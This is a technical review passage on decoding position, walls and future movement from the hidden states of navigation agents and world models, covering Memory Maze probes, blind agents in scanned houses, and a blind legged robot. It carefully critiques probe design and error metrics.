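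This is a hypothesis supported by a picture, but the numbers fit it fairly well. If the state represented every place and its mirror image identically, a decoder could reach only about 50% accuracy, so 68.5% implies that the state kept some information about which end the agent was at. The decoder also read only the last LSTM. The first one, which the team thinks supplies the current goal, could have held more of that information.

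### Decoding position from a picture-guided agent

*Lessons from reinforcement learning for biological representations of space* applied its MLPs, called knowledge decoders, to an agent that Zhu and colleagues designed. This agent receives its current view and a picture of the target view. A feed-forward network combines them into a vector of 512 numbers, which the last layers map to an action. The agent moves in steps of 0.5 m and turns by 90° in simulated rooms such as a bathroom and a kitchen.

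The MLPs recovered the agent's coordinates and heading from this vector, but the distance between two vectors correlated only weakly with the distance between the corresponding places. The correlation was 0.09 in the bathroom and at most 0.24 in the other three rooms. The vectors clustered mainly by target, then by viewing direction. Among pairs with the same target and viewing direction, the correlation rose to 0.67.

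The researchers also averaged the vectors from two places and decoded the result. In a map-like code, this should give the point halfway between them, but the decoded midpoints were erratic. Decoded headings halfway between two views were right on average but varied widely.

This test says something about decoder type, because a linear decoder $f$ always satisfies

$$f\left(\tfrac{1}{2}h_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}h_2\right) = \tfrac{1}{2} f(h_1) + \tfrac{1}{2} f(h_2)$$

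A linear decoder that is accurate at two places must also be accurate at their midpoint, but an MLP can be accurate at both places and far off between them. If the decoded midpoints are scattered, then either the decoder was already inaccurate at the two original places or its accuracy depended on non-linear steps. In the second case, the vector contains the position, but a later layer could not extract it with a weighted sum.

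### Memory Maze

In both experiments the surroundings stayed the same, so an agent's weights could store much of what it needed. *Evaluating Long-Term Memory in 3D Mazes* (Pasukonis, Lillicrap and Hafner, 2022) introduced Memory Maze, a benchmark that generates a new maze for every episode. Several coloured objects stand in the maze, and the colour of the image's border tells the agent which one to find next. Touching the right object earns one point and changes the border to another colour. The layout and the objects stay fixed within an episode, so an agent that remembers them can take the shortest path each time.

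The mazes range from 9 × 9 cells with three objects and 1,000 steps per episode to 15 × 15 cells with six objects and 4,000 steps. A human player averaged 26.4 points in the smallest maze and 67.7 in the largest, roughly three quarters of the score of an agent that is given the full map. The player scored faster later in each episode, as expected if the task depends on memory.

For probing, Pasukonis and colleagues recorded 30,000 trajectories of 1,000 steps at each of these two sizes. They used a scripted planner that walked to randomly chosen points, with some noise in its actions, instead of a trained agent so that the data would be varied and wouldn't favour any one method. They then trained world models, networks that predict coming observations from past observations and actions, on 29,000 of the trajectories and kept 1,000 for testing. The test mazes are new to both the world model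 and the probe. The probes therefore decode the memory of a network that follows the planner's route, which is slightly different from decoding the memory of an agent that chooses its own.

One probe predicts whether each of the 81 or 225 tiles in a fixed grid is a wall. Another predicts where each object is relative to the agent, which is close to decoding a past displacement. If the agent touched the red object 200 steps ago, the vector to that object is nearly the same as the vector to the agent's position 200 steps ago. Both probes are MLPs with four hidden layers of 1,024 units, more than five million weights in total. The score covers only the second half of each trajectory, because the agent cannot remember the layout of rooms it has not yet entered.

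The table gives wall accuracy and the root mean squared error for objects. The error is in grid cells, as in the 2023 conference version of *Evaluating Long-Term Memory in 3D Mazes*. RSSM is the recurrent world model from the Dreamer agent.

| Input to the probe | Walls, 9 × 9 | Walls, 15 × 15 | Objects, 9 × 9 | Objects, 15 × 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (constant prediction) | 80.8% | 78.3% | 4.9 | 8.0 |
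| Features of the current image | 84.1% | 78.7% | 4.1 | 7.5 |
| RSSM, memory reset every 48 steps in training | 89.0% | 80.0% | 2.9 | 6.3 |
| GRU on separately learned image features | 90.0% | 80.2% | 2.8 | 5.9 |
| RSSM, memory carried over in training | 94.0% | 80.5% | 2.5 | 5.8 |
| GRU trained directly to predict the answers | 99.7% | 88.5% | 0.5 | 3.0 |

The constant prediction scores so high because most tiles are the same in nearly every maze. In the small maze, it gets about 16 of the 81 tiles wrong, and the best RSSM gets about 5 wrong. In the large maze, the constant prediction gets 49 wrong and the best RSSM gets 44 wrong, so almost none of the layout is readable. Even a network trained to output the walls gets 26 wrong there, which suggests the large maze is hard for this kind of network in general.

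Lack of memory seems to hold the agents back. When Pasukonis and colleagues added object-position prediction to Dreamer's own training, its score rose from 31.4 to 44.5 in the 11 × 11 maze and from 5.6 to 14.7 in the 15 × 15 maze.

### Why a linear probe fails on the walls

Pasukonis and colleagues also varied the depth of the wall probe in the 9 × 9 maze, testing a linear probe and MLPs with 1, 2, 4, 5, 6 and 7 layers. The linear probe did poorly. Accuracy rose with depth up to four layers and then levelled off.

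The linear probe would struggle to decode the maze even if the RSSM stored it neatly, so its poor result does not establish that the RSSM stores the maze in a tangled form. The probe has to place the walls on a fixed grid, but the world model receives only images and actions, which don't reveal where the agent is on that grid. At best, the model can store the walls relative to something available to it, such as the agent's current pose. Pasukonis and colleagues therefore give the probe the agent's true position and orientation as extra inputs. To answer correctly, the probe must use the position to select which part of the memory to read, which is hard to do with a linear function.

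A corridor of three tiles can show the problem. The agent stands on tile 1 or tile 3, and its memory has two entries. $L$ is 1 if a wall is directly to the agent's left, and $R$ is 1 if a wall is directly to its right. The probe must predict whether tile 2 has a wall. $P$ is 0 when the agent is on tile 1 and 1 when it is on tile 3.

| Agent's position | $P$ | $L$ | $R$ | Wall on tile 2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
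| Tile 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| Tile 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | No |
| Tile 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | No |
| Tile 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Yes |

A linear probe that answers yes when its output is positive fails here for the same reason as in the earlier example of an agent facing east or west. Whatever its weights, its outputs for the two "yes" rows and for the two "no" rows have the same total, although the first total would have to be positive and the second zero or negative. An MLP with two hidden units solves the problem:

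$$\max(0,\, R - P) + \max(0,\, L + P - 1)$$

On tile 1 this equals $R$, and on tile 3 it equals $L$. The real probe has to make this kind of selection for 81 tiles and every position and direction the agent can have.

The object probe has less need for this step because its outputs are already relative to the agent. Comparing linear and deeper probes on the objects would therefore reveal more about how the RSSM stores information, but Pasukonis and colleagues made that comparison on the walls.

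### What the gap between a linear probe and an MLP means

If an MLP scores much higher than a linear probe, getting from the memory to the answer requires a non-linear step. That step may be necessary because of how the network stores the information, how the researchers defined the answer, or both.

Pasukonis and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that their MLP simply learned the task. Layers beyond the fourth add little, and a four-layer probe on an untrained RSSM only marginally beats the constant baseline of 80.8%. So the 94% depends on what the RSSM learned. But neither check rules out the possibility that the trained memory holds only part of a room and that the MLP, after training on 29,000 mazes, fills in the rest from what rooms usually look like.

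A more recent experiment shows how much the choice of probe can matter. *Grid or Nodes?* (McMillen and Yilmaz, 2026) studies FloWM, a world model that tracks coloured blocks sliding across a room. Its memory is a top-down grid of learned features centred on the agent. After 70 frames of video, the model receives only the agent's actions for another 70 steps, and a probe has to predict the exact cell of each block.

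McMillen and Yilmaz used a linear probe with 1,282 parameters that reads one cell at a time, and a convolutional probe that reads the whole grid. The convolutional probe has 7.06 million parameters for each block colour, more than half as many as FloWM. For blocks within the camera's field of view, the two scored nearly the same, with 95.7% for the linear probe and 96.5% for the convolutional one. For blocks outside it, the linear probe found 66.1% and the convolutional probe 88.6%. They conclude that the convolutional probe computes part of the position of the out-of-view blocks. They add that the probes differ in how many cells they read as well as in capacity, so some of the gap could come from information that FloWM stored in a neighbouring cell.

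A claim that a memory "contains" 89% or 66% of the blocks is therefore incomplete without a description of the probe. Linear and MLP scores are also easier to compare when a linear probe could in principle predict the target.

### Memory Maze scores since 2022

The choice of vector matters as well as the choice of probe. *Facing Off World Model Backbones* (2023) ran the Memory Maze probes on newer kinds of world model. One, built from S4 layers, reached only 88.4% on the small maze's walls, below the 95.0% of an updated RSSM. The researchers had probed the layers' output, and they suspected that it held mostly local information while the layers' internal state held older information. That state is typically 64 times larger than the output, which made it impractical to probe, so they switched to a related layer, S5, with a smaller internal state. Probing that state raised wall accuracy to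 98.3%, or between one and two wrong tiles out of 81. In the large maze, accuracy was still only 81.8%. The switch changed the network as well as the vector, so the change of vector may not explain all of the improvement.

These 2023 figures appear to be the best so far on the wall and object probes, because later work on Memory Maze mostly measures other things. *On Memory* (2025) scores how well world models reproduce images 10 to 50 steps ahead. *Hierarchical Spatiotemporal World Modeling with Content-Adaptive Spatial Addressing* (2026) comes closer to position decoding, as it decodes how far a model's estimate of its own position drifts as it adds up its movements. It finds more drift on newly collected trajectories than on the official data. In the new training set, 4.4% of actions end in a collision with a wall, which makes the actual movement differ from the intended one.

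Scores on the task itself have risen much more. R2I, the agent in *Mastering Memory Tasks with World Models* (2024), beat the human player in the three smaller mazes but scored 40.9 in the largest, only 60% of the human score. *Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Burchi, Dharejo and Timofte, 2026) set a new record by letting the agent keep training during each test episode. By the end of an episode in the largest maze, this training had raised R2I's reward per step by 53.7%. The method stores part of the episode's memory in the network's weights, so a probe that reads only the hidden state could not find that part.

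## Blind agents in scanned houses: decoding where they were and will be

The world models in Memory Maze received images but no coordinates. Wijmans and colleagues instead trained blind agents, which receive their exact position and heading at every step but nothing about their surroundings. A wall affects these inputs only when the agent runs into it and moves less than it otherwise would. An agent can learn about a particular house only from where it managed to walk and where it was blocked, so its past positions matter more than they would to an agent with a camera.

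### What the agent receives

At each step the network gets five inputs: the goal's coordinates, the agent's position, its heading, its last action, and its distance to the goal, capped at 0.5 m. The researchers added the capped distance because agents didn't learn to stop reliably without it. All coordinates are relative to the starting pose, and the sensor and movements are noise-free. The network converts each input into 32 numbers and passes all 160 to its three-layer LSTM.

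Wijmans and colleagues tested the blind agents on 1,008 episodes in 18 Matterport3D buildings that the agents had not seen before. The goals were between 1.2 and 30 m away, and the shortest walkable path was always at least 10% longer than the straight line. The agents succeeded in 95.1% of episodes, with an SPL of 62.9%. Dividing SPL by the success rate gives an average path efficiency of about 0.66 in the successful episodes. An agent with a depth camera had a similar success rate and an SPL of 83%.

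For comparison, the researchers programmed a "Bug" algorithm, a classic method for robots that can sense only their own position. It heads straight for the goal, follows any wall it hits, and heads for the goal again once it gets past. The hard part is choosing whether to follow the wall left or right, so the researchers gave it the better direction every time. It always reached the goal, but its SPL was only 46%. The blind agents found shorter routes without that help.

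The agents also spend most of an episode near a wall, although the reward favours straight paths. The researchers suspected that the agents do this because they don't know the building. To test this, they trained each agent in a single house, with coordinates that stayed the same from episode to episode. These agents learned to take nearly the shortest path (99% SPL) and did not follow walls, but they never succeeded in a new house.

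With fixed coordinates, a network's weights can store which positions are passable, much as the maze agents' weights could store which view belonged to which place. In the main experiment, the point 3 m east of the start can be a kitchen in one episode and a wall in the next, so only the hidden state can store which it is.

### How much of the route the agent needs

To find out how far back useful memory extends, Wijmans and colleagues limited it. With a memory budget of $B$ steps, they rebuild the hidden state before every action, starting from zeros and running the LSTM over the last $B$ observations only:

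$$(h_{t-B}, c_{t-B}) = (0, 0), \qquad (h_i, c_i) = \text{LSTM}\big(o_i, (h_{i-1}, c_{i-1})\big) \;\text{ for } i = t-B+1, \dots, t$$

With $B = 100$, the action at step 500 depends on observations 401 to 500, and the action at step 501 on observations 402 to 501. Performance kept improving as the budget grew to about 1,000 steps, in which the agent walks 89 m on average. It would have leveled off at a small budget if the agent needed its memory only for recent events, such as a collision.

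Performance may level off near 1,000 steps because few episodes last longer, rather than because the LSTM can't retain anything older. The limit doesn't affect an episode that ends within $B$ steps. At the agent's average pace and efficiency, even a goal 30 m away takes only about 500 steps, so the gains as $B$ approaches 1,000 must come from unusually long episodes.

The researchers themselves raise the other complication, which is that the truncated agent runs outside its training conditions. It is in effect partway through a route that it might never have taken had it started where its memory now begins. Its inputs are also combined in an unfamiliar way. During training, an empty hidden state always came with a position of zero, because both occur only at the start of an episode, but the budget test combines an almost empty state with a position that may be 8 m from the origin. This mismatch,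 rather than missing information, could cause some of the damage at small budgets.

They therefore also trained agents with a fixed budget from the beginning. These did better than the truncated agents, which suggests that the mismatch had hurt performance. But even the agent with the largest budget, 256 steps, did not match one with unlimited memory. Larger budgets required too much compute, since training with a budget of 128 already takes 128 times as much. Performance also didn't rise steadily with the budget. The researchers suspect a side effect of the method, which in effect multiplies the data in each training update by the budget, so the shortfall at 256 steps may be partly a training problem. Still, both versions of the test suggest that memory is useful over hundreds of steps.

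In *Contact-Consistent Learning of Persistent Route Memory for Blind Legged Navigation*, Feng, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a four-legged robot without cameras or range sensors to find its way through simulated mazes, and tested whether it could remember a dead end. In the test, the robot walks into a branch that ends at a wall, touches the wall, backs out, makes a longer detour, and must then avoid that branch. With the same training budget, a policy whose memory covers only a short window succeeded in 20% of trials, a GRU that kept its state for the whole episode in 57%, and the best policy in 95%. The best policy passed its memory through a vector of 32 numbers, which it had learned to match to a summary of the walls it had touched and the ground it had covered.

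Even the best memory faded over time and distance. The robot picked the correct branch 70% of the time when 20 seconds separated the contact from the decision, and was at chance after 30 seconds. It was also at chance after walking 16 m between the two, much less than the 89 m in the budget test. But the two distances measure different things, because Feng and colleagues tested how long the robot remembered one fact, while the budget test measures how far back additional observations still help on average.

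### Detecting a collision without a touch sensor

The blind agent can locate a wall only by touching it, so its hidden state ought to register collisions. The linear collision probe detects them with 98% accuracy from the whole state and 96% from just ten of its numbers. To find those ten, Wijmans and colleagues refitted the probe with a penalty on the absolute size of its weights, which pushes most weights to zero, and kept the numbers with the largest weights. When they projected the ten numbers onto a plane, the states formed four clusters: one for collisions, one for unobstructed forward steps, and two for turns.

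A collision shows only in the change of position, so the network must carry the previous position, or something equivalent, across at least one step. Subtracting the two positions isn't enough, because a linear probe can't detect collisions from movement and heading alone. A free step east and a free step west change the agent's position by +0.25 m and −0.25 m, which add up to zero, while failed steps in the same two directions don't change it at all. The headings are the same in both pairs, so any weighted sum of movement and heading has the same total for the free pair as for the failed pair. Since a linear probe does detect collisions from the hidden state, the LSTM has already carried out the non-linear step needed to separate them.

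The researchers take this as strong evidence that the agent has learned a collision sensor. An untrained-network control would strengthen the case, because a randomly initialised LSTM also applies non-linear functions to its inputs, and some of its 3,072 numbers might separate collisions by luck. Luck is less likely because ten numbers are nearly sufficient. The probe covers only the most recent action, so it can't show whether the state still holds information about a collision from 200 steps ago.

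### Where the agent was

The position decoders go further back, with horizons of up to 256 steps. Wijmans and colleagues trained these MLPs on episodes in the training houses, then compared them with the shuffled-state baseline in houses new to both the agent and the decoder.

| 100 steps into the past | Absolute error | Relative error |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder | 1.0 m | 0.55 |
| Shuffled-state baseline | 3.2 m | 1.0 |

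The baseline's relative error of 1.0 matches a prediction of no movement, as expected when the coordinates depend on each episode's random starting direction. If the baseline does predict roughly no movement, its absolute error of about 3.2 m is also the typical distance between the agent's current position and its position 100 steps earlier. The agent walks about 9 m in 100 steps, so its routes bend and double back a great deal. An error of 1.0 m is small for such winding paths.

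The decoder's absolute error is about 31% of the baseline's (1.0 versus 3.2), but its relative error is still 0.55. The higher figure means that the decoder's errors are proportionally larger when the true displacement is short, such as when the agent walked away and returned to nearly the same place.

### What the current position gives away

The agent receives its position at every step, so finding its present position in the hidden state doesn't show that the network worked it out by adding up the agent's movements. Past positions are no longer in the input, so a decoder can recover one only if the network stored something about it or if the decoder can infer it from the agent's current inputs.

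A decoder could infer a surprising amount about past positions without any record of the route, because every episode begins at the origin. At step 100, the agent's position 100 steps ago was the origin, and the displacement back to it is the current position with its sign reversed. A decoder that could read the current position and the step count would therefore get this pair exactly right. At step 125, the target is the position at step 25, when the agent had walked only about 2.2 m at its average pace. Guessing the origin would usually be off by less than 2.2 m, which beats the baseline's 3.2 m. This guess gets worse later in the episode, but short episodes contain only early pairs.

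The shuffled-state baseline can't account for this, and Wijmans and colleagues report no other comparison for their position decoders. Without an observation-only control, we don't know how much of the drop from 3.2 m to 1.0 m comes from memory. Such a control seems unlikely to reach 1.0 m on routes this winding, and the memory-budget test independently suggests that the agent keeps old information. Reporting the error separately for early and late steps would also help, since the starting point is a poor guess 500 steps into an episode.

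The perfect position sensor also limits how far these results carry over to physical robots. When Feng and colleagues moved their policy to a real four-legged robot, the robot had to estimate its position from its own joints and inertial sensors. It succeeded in 87% of 30 trials and re-entered the dead-end branch in 17%. When an external system supplied the target's relative position instead, success rose to 93% and the robot never re-entered the branch. Feng and colleagues conclude that the robot's memory still held the correct side but its position estimate had drifted, so it applied the memory at the wrong place. The simulated blind agents can't make this kind of mistake, so their hidden states don't need to track uncertainty about where anything happened.

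### Where the agent will be

Decoders trained on future displacements do much worse. Ten steps ahead, they beat the shuffled-state baseline in both absolute and relative error. At longer horizons, their absolute error is about the same as the baseline's and their relative error is higher.

Even successful decoding ten steps ahead is weak evidence of a plan. Ten steps cover only about 0.9 m on average, and Wijmans and colleagues don't compare their decoders with a constant-velocity forecast, so it isn't clear whether the hidden state helps predict future position any better than the current heading and last action do.

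At long range, the decoder is as good as chance on one score and worse than chance on the other. The researchers attribute this discrepancy to backtracking. When the agent turns around, the decoder makes large systematic errors, and these are divided by small distances because the agent often ends up close to where it was.

In a made-up example, four agents have hidden states that a decoder can't tell apart. Each agent is walking towards its goal, and the decoder must predict how far the agent will have moved in that direction after 100 steps. The best prediction is 1 m under both squared error and the Huber loss with a 1 m threshold. The chance prediction is no movement.

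| What the agent does | True displacement | Decoder's error | Decoder's relative error | Chance error | Chance relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walks on freely | 4 m | 3 m | 0.75 | 4 m | 1 |
| Works its way along a wall | 1.75 m | 0.75 m | 0.43 | 1.75 m | 1 |
| Turns back, then returns | 0.25 m | 0.75 m | 3 | 0.25 m | 1 |
| Turns back for good | −2 m | 3 m | 1.5 | 2 m | 1 |
| **Mean** | | **1.88 m** | **1.42** | **2 m** | **1** |

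The mean absolute errors are nearly equal, but the decoder's mean relative error is 42% higher than chance, entirely because of the two agents that turned back. This pattern arises whenever some agents turn back and the hidden state doesn't reveal which ones. It can occur even with a well-trained decoder, since the decoder in this example is the best possible one for its loss.

A recurrent network can carry information about events many steps ahead. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) examines a network that plays a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. A linear probe on the network's hidden state predicted which way boxes would move, and was right more than 90% of the time even 50 steps in advance. The Sokoban network sees the whole board, while the blind agent detects a wall only by hitting it.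 The two probes predict different things, so their scores aren't directly comparable, but the contrast suggests that the blind agent's future can be decoded only a short way ahead more because the agent lacks information about the house than because of a general limit of recurrent networks.

### Would an agent walk into a known dead end?

Wijmans and colleagues also argue that backtracking could not have been decodable. A decoder could predict it only if the agent's internal state encoded that its path would be wasteful and the agent took that path anyway. Training rewards reaching the goal quickly, so they argue that an agent with this information would not take the path.

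A well-trained agent has good reason to avoid a path that is certain to be useless, because the detour delays its reward for reaching the goal. Training multiplies a reward $n$ steps away by $0.99^n$. If the goal is 100 steps away, the final reward of 2.5 is worth 0.92 at the moment of choice. Walking 3 m into a dead end and back out takes at least 42 steps, and a 42-step delay lowers that value to 0.60. The agent would also first lose reward for moving away from the goal.

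Most real choices involve a risk of a dead end, though, not a certainty. Suppose one corridor leads to the goal in 40 steps with a probability of 70%. Otherwise a wall blocks it, and the agent finds this out after 30 steps, spends 18 turning around and 30 walking back, and then takes a safe route of 160 steps, for a total of 238. The expected cost of trying the corridor is

$$0.7 \times 40 + 0.3 \times 238 = 99.4 \text{ steps}$$

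compared with 160 for taking the safe route immediately. The agent should try the corridor even if its hidden state correctly represents a 30% risk of having to come back. A decoder that outputs a single point can't express that risk. One that outputs probabilities could, so the failure of the point decoders doesn't show that the agent has no information about possible backtracking.

Backtracking can be part of the plan. Suppose a blind agent is at a long wall with one door, an unknown distance to the left or right. Computer scientists call this the cow-path problem, in which a cow has to find a goal on one of several paths that meet only at its starting point, and notices the goal only on reaching it. One good method for two paths is to go 1 m one way, return, go 2 m the other way, return, and keep alternating and doubling the distance. With the best fixed plan, the cow walks at most nine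 times the distance to the goal. Ma and Yin (2026) explain in *On the Cyclic Assumption of the Cow-Path Search Algorithm* that randomising the search lowers the expected ratio to about 4.6, and prove that no method beats the best one that visits the paths in a fixed rotation. In all these methods the turning points don't depend on where the goal is, so a searcher following one would know, on setting out, where it would turn back if it hadn't found the door.

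*Tight asymptotic competitive ratio for the Canadian Traveller Problem on unit-weighted grids* (Chernyshev, Marin and Pyrko, 2026) studies a similar problem, in which a traveller has a map of a street grid but can't see which streets are closed until it reaches them. The obvious strategy is to always take the shortest route that still seems open, but on some grids with 100 closures, this makes the traveller walk at least 40 times the length of the shortest open route. In the paper's strategy, the traveller explores the closures it meets within a square around the start. If there is no way through, it returns to the start and doubles the size of the square. The worst-case ratio of the distance walked to the shortest open route then grows only with the square root of the number of closures, and no fixed strategy can improve on that growth rate. The paper also constructs a grid with 100 closures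 on which a traveller following any fixed strategy has to retrace its steps and walk at least ten times the length of the shortest route.

These guarantees are for the worst case, while the blind agents learned to do well on average in ordinary houses, so they may never search this way. But the results show that an agent trying to arrive quickly can still take a path with a planned return, contrary to the argument from the training objective.

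The Sokoban network is a more direct counterexample because researchers observed the behaviour in a trained agent. It loses 0.1 points for every step, yet it sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that these loops give the network time to compute before it makes a move it can't undo. Its predicted plan improved about 60% faster per step during loops than at other times. When the researchers made it wait for six steps at the start of a level, about 75% of the early loops disappeared. An agent trained to be fast can therefore learn to take a path back to where it started if the delay helps it later. A blind agent has less to gain from such pauses, since it can undo almost any move by walking back, but it might well take a detour to find out where a wall ends.

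The simpler part of the paper's explanation still holds. Before a blind agent reaches the end of a corridor, nothing in its inputs shows that the corridor is closed, so neither the agent nor a decoder can reliably predict the return. Hitting the end wall gives the agent this information, and if the agent uses it, its next movements should be easier to predict. One could test this by measuring the future decoder's error separately just before and just after the collision.

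In the legged robot, a past contact makes the next move predictable. Feng and colleagues brought the robot to the same junction in the same physical state after it had touched a wall in either the left or the right branch. It turned left or right at about 0.9 radians per second, depending on which wall it had touched, and chose the open branch every time. When they reset only its contact memory at the junction, it chose the open branch 49% of the time.

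## Blind agents in scanned houses: the detours that decoders miss

Decoding error can vary widely along a route, even when it averages 1.0 m at 100 steps. Wijmans and colleagues found that their decoders do badly on detours, the loops an agent walks while it looks for a way around an obstacle. They conclude that the agent "forgets" its detours, meaning its hidden state keeps the information that helps it reach the goal and drops the rest.

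There is good reason to expect something like this, because the LSTM can't keep every detail of a long route, and the agent has little use for its exact path through a dead end once it has left. But the evidence is a difference in decoding error, which can arise for reasons unrelated to the agent's memory.

### Marking the detours by hand

The researchers picked 216 episodes at random from the evaluation houses and marked the detours by hand. They counted as a detour any part of the path that roughly forms a loop, typically a walk out and back. The agent made at least one detour in 62% of the episodes and averaged 0.95 detours per episode overall, which works out to about 205 detours in 134 episodes. The average detour lasted 101 steps and covered 8.23 m.

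Whoever marked the detours could see the whole path, including how it ended, but an agent entering a side room can't know it is on a detour until something makes it turn back. It could only start to drop the detour from memory after that point. The labeller also has to judge where each loop begins and ends, and Wijmans and colleagues give no measure of how closely two people's labels would agree.

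### Three kinds of moment

The researchers classify each moment they want to decode as outside any detour, inside a detour, or at the exit, which is the last 10% of a detour's steps. In an average detour, the exit lasts about ten steps and covers 0.8 m. For each moment, they decode the agent's position from the hidden state $k$ steps later and compute the relative error.

They also restrict which later moments count. If the decoded moment is outside any detour, the later one must also be outside, with no detour between them. If the decoded moment is inside a detour or at its exit, the later one must belong to the same detour or to none. These rules stop one detour from affecting the measurement of another. Comparing the categories at the same $k$ ensures that the positions are equally old.

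At equal $k$, relative error is higher for positions inside a detour than outside one. Exits are much easier to decode than the rest of the detour. The researchers suggest that an exit works like a landmark in human and animal navigation, a place worth remembering because the useful part of the route continues from there.

However, the curve for positions inside detours combines hidden states from during the detour with hidden states from after it. With a 101-step detour and $k = 50$, a little over half of these positions are paired with a hidden state from during the detour. When $k$ is above 100, none are. The short-horizon part of the curve therefore mostly reflects detours in progress, and only the long-horizon part can show whether the agent has forgotten a detour it has finished. For exits, nearly all the hidden states come from after the detour.

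### The map of visited places

Wijmans and colleagues illustrate the effect with their other decoder, which marks every visited place on a top-down map. A small MLP turns the state's 3,072 numbers into a coarse 6 × 6 grid with 128 features per cell. Further layers double the grid's resolution four times, to 96 × 96, and give each cell a score for "visited" and one for "not visited". The decoder is trained on 30 evenly spaced moments from each episode. In their example, it assigns lower confidence to a detour than to the rest of the path.

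They use this decoder only for pictures because its map doesn't give the order of the agent's positions and so can't show how error changes with $k$. If the agent crosses its own path, the map doesn't show which visit the hidden state retained.

For studying forgetting, though, the map has two advantages over the displacement decoders. Its scores aren't divided by the distance the agent moved, and it can mark two possible places at once, while a displacement decoder has to output a single point, which may lie between them. The faint detour in the picture therefore can't be a side effect of small denominators or of averaging two positions. But the picture shows only one chosen example, and scoring the map on all 205 or so labelled detours would have been a more persuasive test.

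### How a detour can raise the error without any forgetting

Relative error rises when an agent takes a detour or otherwise backtracks, even if the decoder's absolute error stays the same, because it divides by the distance between the two positions. Suppose an agent walks east along a corridor at 8 cm per step. It turns into a side corridor, walks 4 m north to a dead end, comes back, and continues east. Not counting turns, the detour takes 100 steps. The table shows the relative error at a horizon of 100 steps if the decoder is always off by 1 m.

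| Decoded moment | Distance to the agent 100 steps later | Relative error |
|---|---|---|
| Outside any detour | 8.0 m | 0.13 |
| 10 steps into the detour | 1.1 m | 0.88 |
| At the dead end, 50 steps in | 5.7 m | 0.18 |
| At the exit, 90 steps in | 7.2 m | 0.14 |

The decoder is equally accurate everywhere, yet its relative error is lowest outside detours, slightly higher at the exit and highest inside, the same ranking the researchers found. Relative error is low at the exit because the agent spends almost all of the next 100 steps walking away from it. The comparison with exits therefore does not rule out small denominators as the cause of the higher relative error inside detours.

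A decoder could even produce this ranking without any information about the route. Suppose it reads only the agent's current position and assumes that the agent has walked straight from the start at 8 cm per step. The agent is now 8 m east of its start and made the same detour halfway along. Fifty steps ago, the agent was leaving the detour, and the decoder correctly places it 4 m back along the corridor. A hundred steps ago, the agent was at the dead end, but the decoder places it at the start, 5.7 m away. On a route with no detour, this decoder would be right at every horizon.

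Real routes bend too much for such guesses to work well, but some of the advantage probably remains. For the "outside" category, the matching rules require a stretch of path without any detour, and every episode starts at the origin. Positions on a fairly direct path between two known points are easier to guess than positions in a side room.

Training may also make the decoder worse at detours. Most of its training pairs probably come from more direct parts of routes, so improving predictions there lowers the average error more than the same improvement on detours. The training data must include some detours, because the agent can't recognise the training houses and has to search for a way through them too. But detours come in many shapes, and the data may contain few examples of any particular one.

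The averaging in the two-door example can also pull predictions towards the direct path. If the hidden state shows that the agent was in a side room 100 steps ago, but not which side of the corridor the room was on, the decoder will predict the corridor. It would make the same prediction if the state contained no trace of the side room, so we can't tell from a high error whether the agent has lost one detail or the whole detour.

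Finally, the hidden state may contain the detour in a form that this decoder can't read. A larger MLP, or one trained on more detours, might recover more. The agent might also store what it learned from the detour without storing the path. After walking into a dead end, it would benefit from remembering that the passage is closed, but not from remembering that it was 2 m inside it 140 steps ago. The displacement decoders test only whether the agent remembers where it was a given number of steps ago.

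Wijmans and colleagues cite forgetting as part of the reason why a second agent given the first one's memory skips the detours. But an agent that remembered a dead end as a dead end would also skip it, so the skipping alone doesn't show that the first agent forgot the detours.

### What the exits do rule out

Exits are evidence that rarity alone doesn't explain why detours decode badly, since they make up only a tenth of each detour yet decode better. Rarity could still matter for positions unlike those on the main route. An exit lies almost on that route, so the decoder can treat it like any other point there, but it can't do the same for the middle of a loop.

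The results for exits also make it less likely that confusing house layouts explain the poor decoding of detours. Such layouts presumably lead to more detours and might make every position harder to decode, but the exits come from the same episodes as the rest of the detours. For the same reason, a detour doesn't seem to disrupt the hidden state so badly that everything around it becomes unreadable.

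The other explanations remain possible, because small denominators, guesses along a direct path, and averaging would each make exits easy to decode. Averaging would do so because the average of several possible routes is more likely to pass near an exit than through the far end of a side room. The comparison also doesn't show whether the state holds the detour in a form the decoder can't read.

The exit category is also sensitive to the labels. If the person marking an average detour put its end ten steps too late, the whole exit would be ordinary walking along the main route, which would be easy to decode. Scoring the first tenth of each detour separately would be a useful check, because it is as rare as the exit and also lies near the main route. If it decoded as well as the exit at the same distance from the agent, location would explain the exit's advantage, and there would be no need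 to treat the exit as a landmark.

The experiment shows that these decoders recover positions on detours with higher relative error. It is much weaker evidence that the agent selectively discards those positions.

### Tests that could separate the explanations

The easiest test would reuse the existing decoders and labels, but report the absolute error for each category and compare only pairs with similar distances and the same $k$. This would remove the effect of small denominators. If detours still decoded worse, an observation-only control would then show how much of the gap comes from guessing along direct paths. Only the part of the gap that the control can't reproduce could reflect the agent's memory.

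An untrained-network control would test a different possibility, that complicated paths are harder for a recurrent network to store. A detour involves more turning and more collisions than a straight walk, so it may take more numbers to describe. An untrained LSTM has not learned which places matter for reaching the goal, so if its states showed an equally large gap between detours and other positions, training could not be the reason for the gap. Wijmans and colleagues already generated such states for other experiments.

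Because detours are rare, researchers could give them more weight when training the decoder. About 205 hand-labelled examples are too few for that, but a program could find more, for instance by flagging every stretch in which the agent walks at least 4 m and returns to within 1 m of an earlier position. Researchers could then train larger decoders, and decoders that output probabilities, on many thousands of detours. Recovering the missing positions with any of these decoders would show that the agent had not forgotten them, while failure with all of them would make forgetting more plausible without proving it.

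With that many detours, one could also measure how the decoding error for a single position changes as the agent walks on. Ordinary fading would raise the error gradually. If the agent drops a detour because it turned out to be useless, the error should rise faster after the agent turns back or leaves the loop than it does for an equally old position on the main route.

The blind agents have one goal per episode, so they rarely need to return to a dead end. One could test whether memory depends on the task by training otherwise identical agents on episodes with several goals, some in places the agent had previously visited only on a detour. These agents would benefit from remembering their detours. If a decoder recovered their positions on detours as accurately as those on the rest of the route, but did not do so for the single-goal agents, that would be strong evidence that the agents learn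 which positions to remember.

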